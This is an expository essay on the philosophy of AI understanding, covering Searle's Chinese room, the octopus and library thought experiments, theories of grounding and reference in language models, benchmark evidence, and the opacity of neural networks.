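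*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) bases a definition of knowledge on the same contrast. A Chinese speaker can ask the room to multiply any two numbers. Because there are infinitely many pairs, a finite rule book must contain a method of multiplying rather than a list of products. Choi measures a system's "intelligence density" by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce by the length of its description. A table gets longer with every answer it holds. For conversations of a hundred words, with a vocabulary of 10,000, Block's machine needs 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, so its density is practically zero. A method of multiplying stays the same length however long the numbers are, so its density rises without limit. Choi says that a system that relies on a table memorises, while one that has a general method knows.

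Choi's definition is a helpful way to measure how well something generalises, but an odd account of knowing. It implies that the instructions for long multiplication count as knowing multiplication, while a circuit that adds numbers up to a fixed length does not count as knowing addition, because longer numbers need a bigger circuit. Choi thinks the definition answers Searle's third axiom wherever there are correct answers. Searle could reply that he never doubted a program could correctly answer questions its author hadn't foreseen.

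A language model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes if each weight uses two bytes. That is far too small to hold a table of conversations. Such a model may well have memorised many passages from its training text, but for most of what people ask, it has to work out a reply.

### A picture from 1980

In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* (2026), Kim argues that our intuition about the room depends on an outdated picture of how computers work. In Kim's view, the image of a man turning the pages of a rule book is what persuades us. Kim calls the Chinese room an "implementation-dependent" thought experiment. The trolley problem, which asks whether one may sacrifice one person to save five, doesn't depend on such a picture, since it remains just as hard if a self-driving car replaces the trolley.

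Kim draws on two philosophers to explain why the room has remained persuasive. John Norton holds that thought experiments are disguised arguments, so they should lose their force when their premises stop being true. Tamar Gendler holds that imagining a scene produces intuitions directly, before we examine any premises. So an image could keep convincing people long after the technology behind it had changed.

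According to Kim, the image contains two assumptions. The first is that somebody wrote the rules in advance and that the symbols are related only through those rules, so "mountain" and "river" are connected only if the book connects them. The second is that the system cannot observe its own processing. It makes no difference to the operator whether a question is about emotions or geography.

Modern systems depart from both assumptions. Training shapes a model's weights, and words with related meanings end up with related patterns of numbers. Kim cites evidence that networks trained separately, even on different kinds of data, organise those patterns in similar ways, and suggests this is because the data reflect the same world. On blindness, Kim cites experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. The best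 model named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions.

Kim does not conclude that these models understand. A thermostat keeps track of temperature without understanding heat. The proposal is to stop treating understanding as a single thing that a system either has or lacks, and to divide it into three dimensions. The *structural* dimension is how well relations among a system's internal states match relations among things in the world. The *self-modelling* dimension is how far its reports about its own states really depend on those states. The *phenomenal* dimension is whether there is any experience, anything that it is like to be the system. Kim's profiles look roughly like this:

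| | Structural | Self-modelling | Phenomenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Almost none | Almost none | High, because the operator is conscious |
| Language models | Substantial | Limited | Unknown |
| Language models as "stochastic parrots" | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Human beings | High | High | High |

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argued that language models put words together without any access to meaning. Kim thinks that this criticism and Searle's both treat separate questions as one. On Kim's reading, the room shows only that conscious experience isn't enough for understanding if the other two dimensions are missing. Language models have nearly the opposite profile, so the conclusion about the room doesn't automatically apply to them.

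Kim also asks which of the three dimensions Searle's idea of original intentionality involves. If it is mainly experience, Searle's argument is about consciousness, not understanding. If it requires structure, silicon can apparently have that too. If it requires all three, the term covers several things that can exist without one another.

### Does it matter who wrote the rules?

Searle can reply to Kim that his premise covers every program, including one that runs a trained network, and not only rules written by hand. It would make no difference to the operator whether a programmer or a training procedure had chosen the numbers. The weights don't change during a conversation, so the operator's rules would be as fixed as those in Searle's original room.

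The two dimensions that Kim finds in modern systems don't help the operator either. If related words have related patterns of numbers, he will copy out related patterns without noticing. To insert the concept of a telescope, researchers would hand him a list of numbers to add to the ones on his paper. He may then write out the Chinese for "I notice a thought about telescopes" without knowing that he has. Kim accepts that the formal structure of Searle's argument may survive these findings.

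Kim also describes the room unfairly. A rule book that gave perfect answers about restaurants would have to reflect how restaurants work, so its structural score can't be close to zero. This was true even in 1980, when SAM's restaurant script put ordering before eating and eating before paying. The high score for experience is misleading too, because it reflects the operator's experience of squiggles, which nobody thought would amount to understanding a story.

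Still, Kim's diagnosis weakens Searle's argument somewhat. The argument requires that *nothing* in the room understands, and the operator can't vouch for that. Most readers assume it because a man with a rule book looks like a simple system. If the rule book contains organised information about the world and procedures that track the system's own states, the claim is no longer obvious. It may still be true, but Searle's defenders would have to argue for it.

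### Must understanding be conscious?

A person who understands a sentence usually has some experience of understanding it. If that experience is essential to understanding, a computer without experience understands nothing, however well organised it is inside. Philosophers disagree about whether Searle made consciousness essential to understanding in 1980.

The journalist Robert Wright, in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, says that Searle's 1980 paper "makes no mention of consciousness", or of anything equivalent to it. This is not quite accurate, because near the end Searle says that a different chemistry might "produce consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it", and a little later that getting a computer to feel pain or fall in love is no harder or easier than getting it to think. But Wright is right about the argument itself, since no premise mentions experience and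 Searle's definition of intentionality doesn't require anyone to be aware of it.

By 2010 Searle was describing his conclusion differently, writing that he had shown long ago that implementing a program "is not by itself sufficient for consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia says that the original argument does not directly support this shift from understanding to consciousness and intentionality. The shift does fit Searle's later view that only a state that could become conscious can have original intentionality. David Chalmers concluded from Searle's later writings that consciousness had been the real issue.

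Consciousness had a part in the original story too, because the operator tells us what running the program is like from the inside. Dennett therefore accused Searle of confusing meaning with *awareness* of meaning. Even if a program can't make anyone aware of what its symbols mean, the symbols might still mean something. Searle anticipated this in his 1980 paper, where he says that the computer's trouble is not a lack of "second-order information" about how to interpret its symbols, since the symbols have no interpretation for it in the first place. But the operator's report can't support this claim, because when he says that he doesn't know what the symbols mean, he is reporting exactly that lack of second-order information.

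Philosophers who study understanding itself disagree about whether it requires conscious experience. Kim contrasts David Bourget, who argues that it does, with Stephen Grimm, who describes understanding as the ability to see how things depend on one another. An unconscious system might have that ability. Terry Horgan agrees with the later Searle and thinks the real lesson of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires conscious experience.

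We have everyday reasons to doubt this intuition. We say that a toddler or a dog understands "no" without first forming a view about its inner life. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a stranger case, in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you correctly answer 12, but you consciously experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience determines what you understood, you misunderstood the question and got it right by luck. But if you do this reliably and can explain your answer afterwards, it seems more natural to say that you understood the question and had a peculiar experience.

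But unconscious processing in people is often less capable than conscious thought. Kim mentions patients with blindsight, who can tell some visual stimuli apart although they have no experience of seeing them. Their ability is limited, and few people would say they understand what is in front of them. This could mean that understanding requires experience, or only that the information doesn't reach the parts of the brain that reason, plan and speak.

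That second explanation relies on Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person who has it, and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, uses this distinction to argue that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness. Where they do, he says, they depend on access consciousness, and current AI models can have the relevant parts of it. He thinks being such a system might feel "just like being dead", and he doesn't claim that the models have experiences.

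Masley compares "understand" with "lift". Only people and animals lifted things until we built machines that could, and nobody now objects to saying a forklift lifts a crate. But whether a crate has been lifted depends only on what happened to the crate. Someone who believes that understanding includes an experience will say that "understand" is more like "enjoy", and that a machine could behave exactly as if it enjoyed its work without enjoying it.

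Wright avoids the problem by proposing a definition, under which a system understands if it processes information in broadly the way human brains do when people experience understanding. Researchers can investigate whether a system meets this definition, but it takes the human brain as the standard, so Block's Martians, who discuss our novels by quite different methods, might not qualify. Masley does better here by asking what abilities a system has and allowing that it might have them for unfamiliar reasons.

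Masley also rejects the idea that the dispute is merely verbal, because people who deny that AI can really think often go on to predict that it will never discover anything new. Searle's argument doesn't support such predictions, since it starts from the assumption that the program answers perfectly. Masley and the later Searle could agree that a certain model has no experience but can reason about hamburgers as well as anyone, and disagree only over whether to call this understanding. The Searle of 1980 would disagree about more than the word, because he would say that the information moving around inside the model isn't about hamburgers at all. That claim would be true or false whether or not the model felt anything.

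## Can a system trained on text learn what words mean?

A language model learns mostly from text, which contains words such as "hamburger" but not the things they refer to. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system that learns only from form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined form as the visible or audible side of a language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate.

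### An octopus and a library

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. The octopus handles small talk well. But when the islander asks for help building a coconut catapult or fending off a bear, Bender and Koller expect its replies to fail, because it has never come across coconuts or bears.

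Bender's 2023 essay *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand* puts a person in a similar position. You know no Thai, and you have unlimited time in the library but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every book that contains pictures or words in another language. You could work out which strings of letters are common and which tend to follow others, and with enough patience you might produce convincing Thai. Bender argues that you still wouldn't know what any of it meant unless you brought in information from outside. Harnad's Chinese–Chinese dictionary raises the same problem, but here you have a whole literature to study instead of one dictionary.

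Both stories descend from the Chinese room, but they are about learning. Searle's operator is given his rules, while the octopus and the library reader have to work out their own, and Bender asks what they could learn from their evidence. Bender and Koller's argument would therefore no longer apply if the octopus could watch the islands through a camera, whereas Searle thought that a camera only gives the operator more symbols. Bender and Koller's argument also doesn't apply to SAM, which got its restaurant script from a programmer who had eaten in restaurants, but Searle's does.

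Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect, but Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would get some wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that current language models often reply plausibly to questions like the one about the catapult. They retell the story with an octopus that the islanders might never detect. This version is much closer to the Chinese room, because it relies on the intuition that the messages mean nothing to the octopus, however good they are.

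A library reader who knew English and could hold all the books in mind might be able to match Thai words to English ones. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, notes that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from separate collections of text in two languages, without using any translations. Words form similar patterns in both languages, and a computer can line the patterns up. Bender can answer that English would then be supplying the meanings, and that a language model has no earlier language to draw on. That seems right, but it narrows her claim. The books evidently contain a great deal about how things in the world are related, though they may lack anything that connects those relations to the world.

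### Parrots in 2021 and since

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which gave this view its best-known slogan. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and refers here to how a language model chooses its words by probability. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language technology, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

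The models of 2021 learned almost entirely by predicting text. Developers now also train models on people's judgements of their answers, and many models take in images and sound. Models also work as agents that run code, open files and see the results. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it. This gives the agent feedback from the world on its use of the word "delete", which is roughly what the sceptics had asked for. But van Duijn and colleagues add that the feedback arrives mostly as more text, and that it changes the model's weights only if developers later train the model on records of such sessions.

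So the octopus is no longer a very accurate picture of a chatbot, but it is still a useful test case. If a system could learn meanings from text alone, nobody would need to argue about whether handling a few images and deleting files supplies what text lacks.

### Five positions

Søgaard sorts the debate by distinguishing two sides of meaning. *Inferential* semantics is about how expressions bear on one another. For example, anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. *Referential* semantics is about how words relate to things, such as "car" to cars. He finds five positions in the literature:

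1. Language models have syntax and no semantics. Søgaard places Searle here, along with Bender and Koller.
2. Models have inferential semantics, but their words don't refer to anything. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this view in 2022.
3. Their words do refer, because relations among a model's internal states match relations among things in the world.
4. Their words refer because the models have joined a community whose members already use those words to refer.
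5. Only chatbots refer, because people have corrected their answers. A model that has merely learned to predict text does not.

Søgaard combines the third and fourth. He thinks colour words get their reference mainly from matching relations, and people's names get theirs mainly from the community.

He also suspects that people who say "only syntax" largely agree with those who say "inferential semantics". Models draw inferences about sentences they have never seen, and they are too small to have memorised their training text, so it would be odd to deny that they have learned how words relate to one another. Searle need not deny this. He would object only to calling it semantics, because the operator could follow a rule that takes him from the Chinese for "car" to the Chinese for "vehicle" without knowing what either word means.

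Piantadosi and Hill would reply that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice, a prime number or a quark, yet we seem to have learned these concepts mostly by learning how they connect with others. Logical words are the clearest case. If a system moves from "A and B" to "A" and to "B", and from "A" and "B" back to "A and B", it is hard to say what more it could learn about "and".

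Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject even this case. An electronic component called an AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. This matches the pattern of the word "and", but the 1s might stand for a high voltage or a bright lamp. They argue that something with this pattern means "and" only if the things it joins can already be true or false. If they are right, relations between words can add to existing meaning but can't create meaning where there is none. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more open to the idea that logical words get their meaning this way, but they think few other words do.

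### Borrowing a reference

Someone who has never met Aristotle can still talk about him. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, this is because each speaker picks up the name from an earlier one, in a chain that leads back to Aristotle. Speakers needn't know anything true about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so Lucy says something false when she repeats the claim, but she is still talking about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer to Peano in the same way, because the text it learns from is more than form and its words come with a history of meaningful use.

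This is a good reply to the octopus argument because it locates the missing link between words and things outside the learner. The octopus also got its signals from people who were talking about coconuts. But Kripke required speakers to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the chain breaks. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't describe it, and that nobody has shown models can't have it.

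Søgaard worries instead that this reasoning seems to give too much weight to the history of the words. A model might learn only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. Its text would still come from the same community as any other model's, so by this reasoning it should refer to Peano whenever it happens to print his name. Søgaard also compares two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the link between slamming and doors, and the other on a chance link between doors and Benny. The first seems to understand the sentence better, but the history of the words doesn't explain why.

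*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that the names in a model's output refer because its designers intended the model to produce true and relevant sentences, much as a thermostat's display states a truth about the temperature. It denies that models inherit reference from the texts they learn from, since training uses those texts only as data about sequences of words. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence. Searle could accept the essay's conclusion anyway, because reference that depends on designers' intentions would be only derived intentionality.

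### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's internal states can be about things without anybody interpreting them. They call this the vector grounding problem. It is Harnad's symbol grounding problem applied to vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers and that the model handles only by arithmetic.

They first separate five things that people call grounding. A word might be connected to sights and movements, to other words, to a database, or to what another speaker has in mind. Each of these connects one representation to another, which leaves open how the second is connected to the world. They therefore think that only the fifth, *referential grounding*, solves the problem, since it connects a representation to the thing itself. Drawing on philosophical theories of how brain states come to represent things, they set three conditions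 for it:

1. The state carries information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. The system uses the state because of that information.
3. Carrying the information is the state's *function*, which it acquired through a history of selection or learning. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts survived by pumping it.

The third condition makes error possible. Smoke without fire doesn't misrepresent anything, but some cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they respond when there is no edge.

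Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have had no contact with enriched uranium, but their thoughts can still be about it because they learned of it from others, and a model can be one more link in that chain. The third condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word looks like a task about words. They answer that developers also train models on people's preferences. If judges pick the more truthful of two answers, and training makes such answers more probable, this favours internal states that help the model produce true statements about the world, so tracking the world becomes the function of those states. They also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can have this effect in limited domains such as board games. There are far more descriptions than situations, so tracking the situation can be more efficient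 than memorising the descriptions.

They conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A model that has only learned to match pictures with captions may have no states whose function is to track anything beyond whether the two match.

However, the judges prefer answers that they believe are true or find convincing, so it is doubtful that their preferences select for truth. If the judges share a misconception, training will favour the answer that repeats it. The function of the resulting states might therefore be to track human approval rather than truth. The training history doesn't settle which, just as the frog's history doesn't settle the choice between flies and food. Training in which a computer runs the model's code and checks the result is a better case for Coelho Mollo and Millière, because the check doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

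Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that tuning a model on preferences is a fairly marginal step. Models already wrote impressively before it, Grindrod argues, so it would be odd if this step gave them intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether an output means anything is a separate question from how impressive it is, since quite simple animals have states that represent things.

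Søgaard argues that the view that only chatbots refer has an absurd consequence. Suppose a model is already so good at conversation that training on human feedback changes none of its weights. On this view, the model would refer after training but not before. If people then shared both files online, some copies would understand language and other, identical copies would not. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a very similar conclusion. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one exactly, and say that its states would not be about anything, because they have no history.

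This is less absurd than Søgaard suggests if the question is about *reference*. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still not money, because it has the wrong history. The same idea is much harder to accept about *understanding*, which we expect to affect what someone can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that models understand anything.

### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's sentences have no meaning. They hold that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

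In support of the first, they imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false. If so, her intention fixes what "bat" means here, even though her listeners would naturally take it to mean the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to every word, because marks and sounds could have meant anything, and something has to tie a speaker to one set of conventions rather than another. The intentions needn't be conscious. Sita only needs to have two concepts, one for each kind of bat, and for one of them to lead her to speak.

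They defend the second premise by describing how models work. They say a model turns the letters of "bat" into the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket, so nothing inside the model could determine which one the word means. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and it cannot detect that its numbers stand for language. And since its training rewards it for predicting tokens, any intentions it has would be about tokens.

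The first of these points is wrong about present-day models. As Grindrod explains, only older systems kept a single fixed vector for each word. In a modern network, the numbers for "bat" change with the surrounding words, as those for "bank" do. A model could therefore have different states for the two kinds of bat, only one of which leads it to write the word. This is close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita. Their point about proteins would count equally against brains, because nothing in an electrical pulse between neurons shows whether it came from a sound or a smell. Their point about training resembles arguing that, because natural selection rewards only reproduction, any intentions animals have must be about reproducing.

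They make a better argument with a different example, a community whose language has exactly the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were also the same, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as a model trained on English. They conclude that meaning makes no difference to the model. Someone who thinks that models borrow their reference from a community can accept the example but reject the conclusion, and say that the same outputs would mean different things in the two communities. The example still shows that the weights alone can't determine what the words refer to.

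Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a model's output to an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand. They argue that readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they accept that people can learn a lot from models this way. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the reply mentions a bat, you will take the word to mean the animal because that reading answers your question, but on their view there is no fact about what the word meant.

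The comparison with an ant leaves out that the ant's path matches the word "bat" by coincidence, while the model produced the word because people have used it in answers to questions about flying mammals. Grindrod builds on this difference. He agrees that the basic training of language models probably doesn't give them mental states that are about things. But he thinks this is the wrong test of whether their sentences have meaning, because sentences can draw on a language that already exists.

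He offers two theories on which a model's words could mean something. The philosopher Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who deal with the thing it names and can add to what the community knows about it, and consumers, who rely on the producers. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". On Grindrod's account, language models are consumers of every name they use. Ruth Millikan explained a word's meaning by what the word does for speakers and hearers that keeps people using it. A word that a model prints has the same meaning if what the word does for people helps to explain why the model printed it. This excludes the ant. It also excludes a program that looks only at the previous word, which picks up too little about why people use the words they do.

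Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice of using a name, but Grindrod drops this requirement. He finds support in Emma Borg's 2008 argument that intentions might explain only how a convention began. On this view, somebody once intended a word to have a certain meaning, others took it up, and now people can follow the convention without forming that intention again.

Grindrod's account of what happens when a model tells somebody the time of a train seems more natural than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. But Searle could accept it and still deny that the model understands. By Grindrod's standard, the notes that leave the Chinese room are meaningful Chinese sentences, even though the operator who writes them knows no Chinese.

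### Defining a word and using it

People usually test whether someone understands a word by asking for a definition and then seeing how they use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models this way on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked a model to define a concept. If it succeeded, they asked it to identify, produce and edit examples of the concept.

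The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed about 40 per cent of the tasks that involved producing or editing examples. When picking out examples, they were wrong a little more than a quarter of the time, which is 55 per cent as often as if they had guessed. One model correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

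The title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a short exam works for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always spot one, so the examiner needn't test both. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, its exam results are much weaker evidence that it understands. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), where she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and says that we lack good methods for measuring its cognition.

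The seven models are now old, and later ones make fewer such mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86 per cent on a stricter measure, which required a model to get all four variants right four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row.

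If a model erred at random on 3 per cent of its attempts, it would get sixteen in a row right only about 61 per cent of the time. The higher figure means that the mistakes cluster, with a model getting most groups right every time and repeatedly failing on a few. Its errors therefore look more like specific inabilities than random slips. Failures of visual perception account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and failing to see steam is weak evidence about whether a model knows what "steam" means.

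People make mistakes on these questions too. A single person got 91 per cent of the original questions right, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only those that at least three out of four people could answer. They had also chosen questions that some earlier model had got wrong. Nobody tested whether people could be right sixteen times in a row. *FlowBench* (2026) reports scores of 94 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 87 per cent for people on a different set of spatial questions about images, such as which of two objects is closer to a third, but the model and the people answered different selections of questions.

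Results like these count against Bender and Koller's prediction, at least for models trained with current methods. Such models can answer questions about bears and catapults, and their remaining failures aren't concentrated on words for things they have encountered only in text. Bender and Koller can still say that the answers mean nothing to the model, but they can no longer support this by pointing to the octopus's wrong replies.

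### What a new proof would show Searle

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant subtracts half of its terms and the permanent adds them all. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

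No model could have copied this proof from its training text, because nobody had written one. If a student had found it, we would take it as overwhelming evidence that she understood what a permanent is.

Searle would not count it as decisive. The operator could have worked through the model's arithmetic and written out the same proof without knowing that it was about mathematics. Both proofs also have versions in Lean, a program that checks each step by applying formal rules, and hardly anyone thinks Lean understands the proofs it accepts. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, but Searle would regard both as symbol manipulation. He would say the same of a model that scored 100 per cent on every test Kelly and colleagues could devise.

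No result can therefore refute or support Searle. When a model defines a rhyme scheme and then gets the rhyme wrong, Bender and Koller can cite the mistake as the kind they expected, but Searle can't, because he would deny understanding even to a model that rhymed perfectly. People who cite a chatbot's mistakes in support of the Chinese room are relying on a different argument.

Searle's position also makes it harder to say what understanding is good for. We normally say that a mathematician found a proof partly because she understood permanents. If a system can find the same proof without understanding anything, then finding it doesn't require understanding. Searle can still say that the mathematician found it through understanding. But then understanding is one way among others of getting results, and he offers no test for which way a system used, just as he offered none for Martians.

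A teacher who wants to know whether a student understands permanents will give her a problem she hasn't seen before. On Searle's view, this test works only because we already know that students have brains like ours. That condition mattered less in 1980, when no program was nearly good enough to need such a test.

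## What is opaque in an AI system, and what in Searle's room?

People often call a language model a "black box" because even its developers can't fully say how it arrives at its replies, although all its parts are open to inspection. *Interpreting opacity*, a talk for the research network AI3SD, starts from the same puzzle. Leading designers call their neural networks opaque, even though we know everything that goes on inside them and usually know their training data and training method too.

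The operator and the network's designers are ignorant of different things, though they seem to be in the same position because he has every rule in front of him and still doesn't know what is going on. It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion about understanding from either kind of ignorance.

### Opaque to whom?

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing mainly about computer simulations in science, gave an influential definition of epistemic opacity. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that an element could be a step between input and output, and that it is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the output.

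On this definition, a system can be opaque only to a particular person, and Zednik adds that its opacity depends on what that person wants to explain. His example is a program that estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan. A bank teller can operate it knowing only what to type in and which figure to pass on. An engineer who wants to improve it has to know about the variables between input and output, while a regulator wants to know whether it discriminates unlawfully. One could explain the same output by the magnetisation of the hardware, by strings of binary digits, or by a goal that those digits represent. Zednik considers all these explanations legitimate, so no single list of facts would make the program transparent to everyone.

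He also warns against equating opacity with not knowing the weights. Developers normally have the weights and are often the first to ask for an explanation. Networks can learn to represent abstract properties that don't correspond neatly to individual weights, so someone could know every weight and still lack the facts that would explain the output.

Humphreys called a system *essentially* opaque to a person who could never know all of its relevant elements. Zednik points out that this limit is practical because it depends on the person's time, money and computing power. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) similarly suggests weighing the benefit of an output against the resources needed to check how it was produced.

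*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites a 2016 paper by Burrell that lists secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a system's scale and complexity as sources of opacity. Secrecy and illiteracy are less interesting to philosophers because a company can publish its weights and people can learn to program. The harder question is what remains opaque to an expert with full access.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

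Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things that such an expert might or might not know:

- *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the general method that takes it from input to output.
- *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run* transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

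A person can have one of these without the others. Programmers can write the same algorithm in very different code, so someone may know the algorithm but be unable to follow a particular program that implements it. Structural transparency requires understanding how the code brings about the result, as well as being able to read it. Creel's example of a functionally opaque program is a climate model that scientists have built over many years from smaller models of clouds, oceans and ice. To make the pieces work together, programmers add "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical justification. Eventually the model may no longer carry out the algorithm that the scientists intended.

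Lehnert's account of how SAM answered why-questions gave readers functional transparency, at least for that part of the program. A language model's code is comparatively easy to understand, but most of it concerns how to multiply and add numbers, and anything specific to hamburgers is in the weights. Creel notes that such a system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. The trained network is the opaque part. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) finds nothing mysterious about the algorithm that guides the learning, since students in introductory courses often write a version of it.

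Humphreys blamed opacity partly on speed, because computers work too fast for people to follow. Creel disagrees. She argues that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people can examine it afterwards and understand it. Searle's story supports her, because the operator carries out the program slowly enough to follow every step, but this doesn't help him discover that he is answering questions about a restaurant.

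### What makes a network opaque?

In 2023, Søgaard distinguished two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how its weights resulted from its training data. He compares these to two ways a doctor might justify a diagnosis of cancer. She might point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or say that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

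Writers have blamed opacity on various properties of neural networks. To find out which of them are sufficient for it, Søgaard proposes taking a model that everyone finds transparent, adding one property, and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. One of his transparent models is a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if–then questions. It might put red cylinders and blue boxes in one group, and red boxes and blue cylinders in another. Another is a simple statistical classifier called Naive Bayes, which treats each feature of the input as separate evidence. His results are as follows:

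| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity: works with continuous quantities | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: output not simply proportional to input | No | No |
| Instrumentality: internal variables with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality: learns from small batches, in an order that matters | No | Yes |

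Size can make a model opaque, because nobody could keep track of a decision tree with a million nested questions. It doesn't produce training-opacity, since each number in a huge Naive Bayes model is still a simple statistic calculated from the data. Nonlinearity alone doesn't make a system opaque. An income tax that starts above a threshold is nonlinear, and people understand it. Instrumentality alone doesn't either, since a variable that combines several others can be easy to understand. Mass is the product of volume and density, and a small decision tree that used it would still be easy to follow.

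Incrementality is different because it concerns a network's training history. Training may change the weights of even a two-weight network millions of times, and their final values can depend on the order of the examples, which developers may not have recorded. Søgaard exempts methods that learn step by step but are guaranteed to reach the same result in any order. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) also argues that full access to the learning mechanism isn't enough to explain what it produces, and attributes this to the complexity of the training process.

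Training-opacity creates a difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who hold that what a model's internal state is about depends partly on the history that gave the state its function. If nobody can reconstruct that history in detail, it will be hard to establish what many of the states are about, even if they are about something. Inference-opacity does not depend on a network's history. Søgaard observes that a network whose random starting weights happened to match a trained network's would be just as inference-opaque.

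He found no inference-opaque small models and suggests, as a bold hypothesis, that there are none. This seems plausible for a reader who knows what the labels mean. But suppose someone writes the tree's questions about colour and shape in Chinese and gives the tree to the operator, with instructions for comparing the characters. The operator could say which character led to which result, but not that the tree was sorting boxes from cylinders.

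### The operator and the engineer

If the rule book in Searle's Chinese room had only three rules, each pairing one incoming shape with one outgoing shape, the operator could explain exactly why he handed back a particular shape by pointing to the rule. He still wouldn't know that he had just wished somebody good morning. The meaning of the shapes is therefore hidden from him whatever the size of the rule book. A longer book would also make it harder for him to trace why he handed back a particular shape.

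The man in the room knows how he produces the answers, but he doesn't know what the symbols refer to. The people outside can read the answers but don't know how the room produces them.

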